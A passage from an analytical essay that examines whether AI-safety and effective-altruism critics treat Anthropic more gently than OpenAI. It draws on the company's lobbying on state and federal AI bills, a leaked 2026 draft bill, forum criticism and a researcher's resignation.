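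The commenter's account is only one person's memory of a party, but it describes how friendliness can delay criticism better than any of the theories about grants do. Challenging a roomful of pleasant people would have been awkward, even though nobody threatened the commenter or mentioned money.

### Lobbying

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made large AI companies write safety plans and let the state sue over inadequate ones before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to face liability only after a catastrophe, or when one was imminent. It also opposed creating a state agency to set and enforce safety rules, arguing that the field had no established best practices yet.

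The legislature fully granted five of Anthropic's nine requests, partly granted three and refused one, according to the late-2025 post. Anthropic wrote a mildly favorable letter about the amended bill but never formally supported it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had already called Anthropic's proposed amendments "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook" because they would have given more committees a chance to kill the bill. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety and thought the existing version could hurt American competitiveness.

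The post also contains a rare specific claim of deference to Anthropic. Its writer says that the company's strong opposition to SB 1047 made some EA-aligned organizations less willing to spend resources supporting the bill. They may have held back to avoid offending Anthropic, which would be capture, or because they thought the bill was less likely to pass without its support. The writer doesn't name the organizations, so nobody can ask them which reason applied.

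In 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines. The bill covered only companies that spent over $100 million on computing power to train their models, and one of its defenders publicly told him his remarks were misleading.

The post concedes that Anthropic's rivals behaved much worse over SB 1047. The companies' records have diverged further since. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt at an AI safety law, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* notes that it was the first large AI company to do so. While most technology executives courted the new Trump administration, Anthropic fought some of its policies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From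 Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI sent subpoenas to SB 53's supporters, and its president helped fund a political committee against AI regulation. These differences are enough to make critics angrier about OpenAI's lobbying, even without a personal reason.

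### The leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

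Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. It required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, without a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the possible harm to its developer, but not the possible harm to the public from leaving it available. He thought it would probably be harder to get a court order against a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI,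 a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, objected that federal regulators couldn't strengthen the rules as the technology changed.

Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put Anthropic's earlier proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and took its damage thresholds from California law. He defended the court's role by saying that a government could abuse the power to halt a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should block a model first and argue afterward. He also thought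 Anthropic was putting its business first.

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was suddenly on the defensive. The dispute was still going on in December, when Amodei replied to a critic on X. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that its wording on state laws was too broad. He strongly denied that Anthropic had given up on strict rules. He wrote that it would support mandatory tests and audits, as well as waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

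Critics got a promise of changes from Anthropic within three days. They harshly criticized it by name over a bill that still asked for more regulation than many of its competitors wanted. This is hard to reconcile with a general fear of criticizing Anthropic, and suggests people expected more of a company that had built its reputation on safety. Muehlhauser's list of critical staff and grantees includes two of Hashim's posts, so the funder had counted at least one of the harsher critics among its own staff or grantees.

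The reaction might have been milder two years earlier. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and advocates thought Congress was ready to pass strong legislation. No comparable OpenAI draft has leaked, so nobody can say whether the company would have faced more or less anger.

### Charges against the company as a whole

The critics of the leaked bill wanted a better bill. Other people have made broader accusations, and most of them spoke as individuals.

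The 2025 EA Forum post about Anthropic's lack of candor said it was dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to EA. It noted that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and suggested that the company acknowledge that EA principles motivate many of its employees. Some readers went further and quoted Daniela Amodei's wedding website, which described the couple's excitement about effective altruism. Others thought quoting it was unfair. One of them, who had tried to hire leaders for EA organizations, said several people had declined because they didn't want the EA Forum discussing their personal lives.

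An Anthropic employee replied that the quoted remarks were misleading, but that many of the comments were uncharitable given how hard it is to talk to a journalist. The employee also pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA, which is a fair point against treating the whole movement as captured.

Another EA Forum writer accused Anthropic's founders of acting as "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI while giving safety as the reason. Most of the evidence comes from their time at OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of the future founders published research showing that language models improve reliably with more data and computing power. The writer, relying on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, argued that these results alerted other laboratories and that Google didn't commit fully until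 ChatGPT appeared. If so, the founders couldn't defend themselves by saying somebody else would soon have done the same.

The writer guesses that OpenAI's existence made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years earlier. Nobody can check that, and the writer admits that the post "is not a balanced analysis". Still, the argument shows a problem with comparing the two companies, since anyone who condemns OpenAI for starting the race over language models is partly condemning people who now run Anthropic.

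The late-2025 post on Anthropic's governance is the most detailed criticism. It covers the promises and the lobbying, and its writer also doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the company's directors remove its chief executive. The agreement that would settle this is private. Several of the new claims rest on unnamed sources. One reader on the EA Forum largely agreed with the post and thought the record weakened Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's defenses of Anthropic.

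In a related LessWrong discussion, an employee of a competitor was glad Anthropic existed, because competition prevents a monopoly and Anthropic does good safety research. The employee considered many attacks on both companies naive. Someone replied that the disagreement was probably about the chance of catastrophe, since compromises that seem sensible when the danger is small are unacceptable when it is large. This would explain why some people condemn both companies and others neither, but not why anyone would condemn only one.

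### Coxon's two charges

Jacob Coxon had worked at both companies. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan reports that he criticized them for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

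This is arguably the more serious charge against Anthropic, because people who understand a danger have less excuse for creating it. It can still sound kinder, since Anthropic's employees at least see the problem. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, adds that Coxon thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

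The two colleagues who backed him hold senior positions, but neither told Anthropic to stop building AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

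Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided such resignations before, while OpenAI had drawn most of the public criticism. Perhaps Anthropic gave its researchers fewer reasons to quit. They may also have been reluctant to leave when a stock market listing was approaching.

### Who asks Anthropic to stop

If Habryka was right, the kind of criticism matters more than the amount:

| Critic | Speaking as | Main charge | What they want |
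|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the post on candor | Individual | Leaders play down their ties to EA | Honesty about those ties |
| Writer of the "accelerationists" post | Individual | Founders sped up the race | An end to the safety community's support |
| Writer of the post on governance | Individual | Broken promises, weak oversight, misleading lobbying | Stronger governance, and answers for employees |
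| Coxon | Former employee | Racing despite knowing the danger | Researchers to demand different conditions |
| Calvin, Bullock and Purser | Staff of organizations | The draft bill is too weak | A stronger bill |
| METR | Organization | A report understated how fast AI was accelerating | More accurate reports |
| Future of Life Institute | Organization | Anthropic weakened its promise to pause | The promise restored |
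| Center for AI Safety | Organization | Anthropic is not a safe company | The public to reject its bid for power |

Most of the organizations ask for improvements, while most of the people who reject the company's whole approach speak as individuals. The Center for AI Safety is the exception. Open Philanthropy once supplied much of the center's revenue, so the center has been the kind of group that Habryka expected to be careful. It is unclear whether the center still depended on that money in November 2026.

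Muehlhauser's earlier description of what his funder tolerated fits this pattern. Posting as lukeprog on November 14, 2024, he wrote that frontier AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that people should criticize "specific reckless behaviors". He added that several grantees regularly criticized leading companies in their official communications. A grantee could take this as permission to object to a company's behavior, but less clearly as permission to demand that the company close.

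Some people suspect that the funder's whole strategy is to help Anthropic. A LessWrong commenter who worked at the training program MATS asked for any evidence of a plan other than "help Anthropic win the race". Someone listed grants to Redwood, MATS, the research group Palisade and an alignment group at New York University. The commenter answered that many MATS trainees go to Anthropic, that the head of the New York group now worked at Anthropic, and that Palisade's best-known project had targeted Meta. By that standard almost any safety grant looks suspicious, because Anthropic can use good safety research whoever pays for it. A grant to a group that had told Anthropic to shut down would be much stronger evidence against the suspicion.

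Safety groups have rarely told OpenAI alone to shut down, so even if they have not demanded this of Anthropic, that would not show they treat it more gently. They asked officials to block OpenAI's restructuring, and asked the company to keep its promises and free its staff to speak. MIRI wants a halt at every company, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked all laboratories to pause.

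Organizations can also treat the companies differently without publishing anything. 80,000 Hours kept advertising some jobs at OpenAI after readers objected. It has also continued to recommend Anthropic, which annoyed the writer who called its founders accelerationists. An Anthropic employee agreed that the company's leaders would probably be sad if 80,000 Hours started telling people not to work there. Anthropic recruits heavily from the movement, so its friends there could hurt it more than they could hurt OpenAI.
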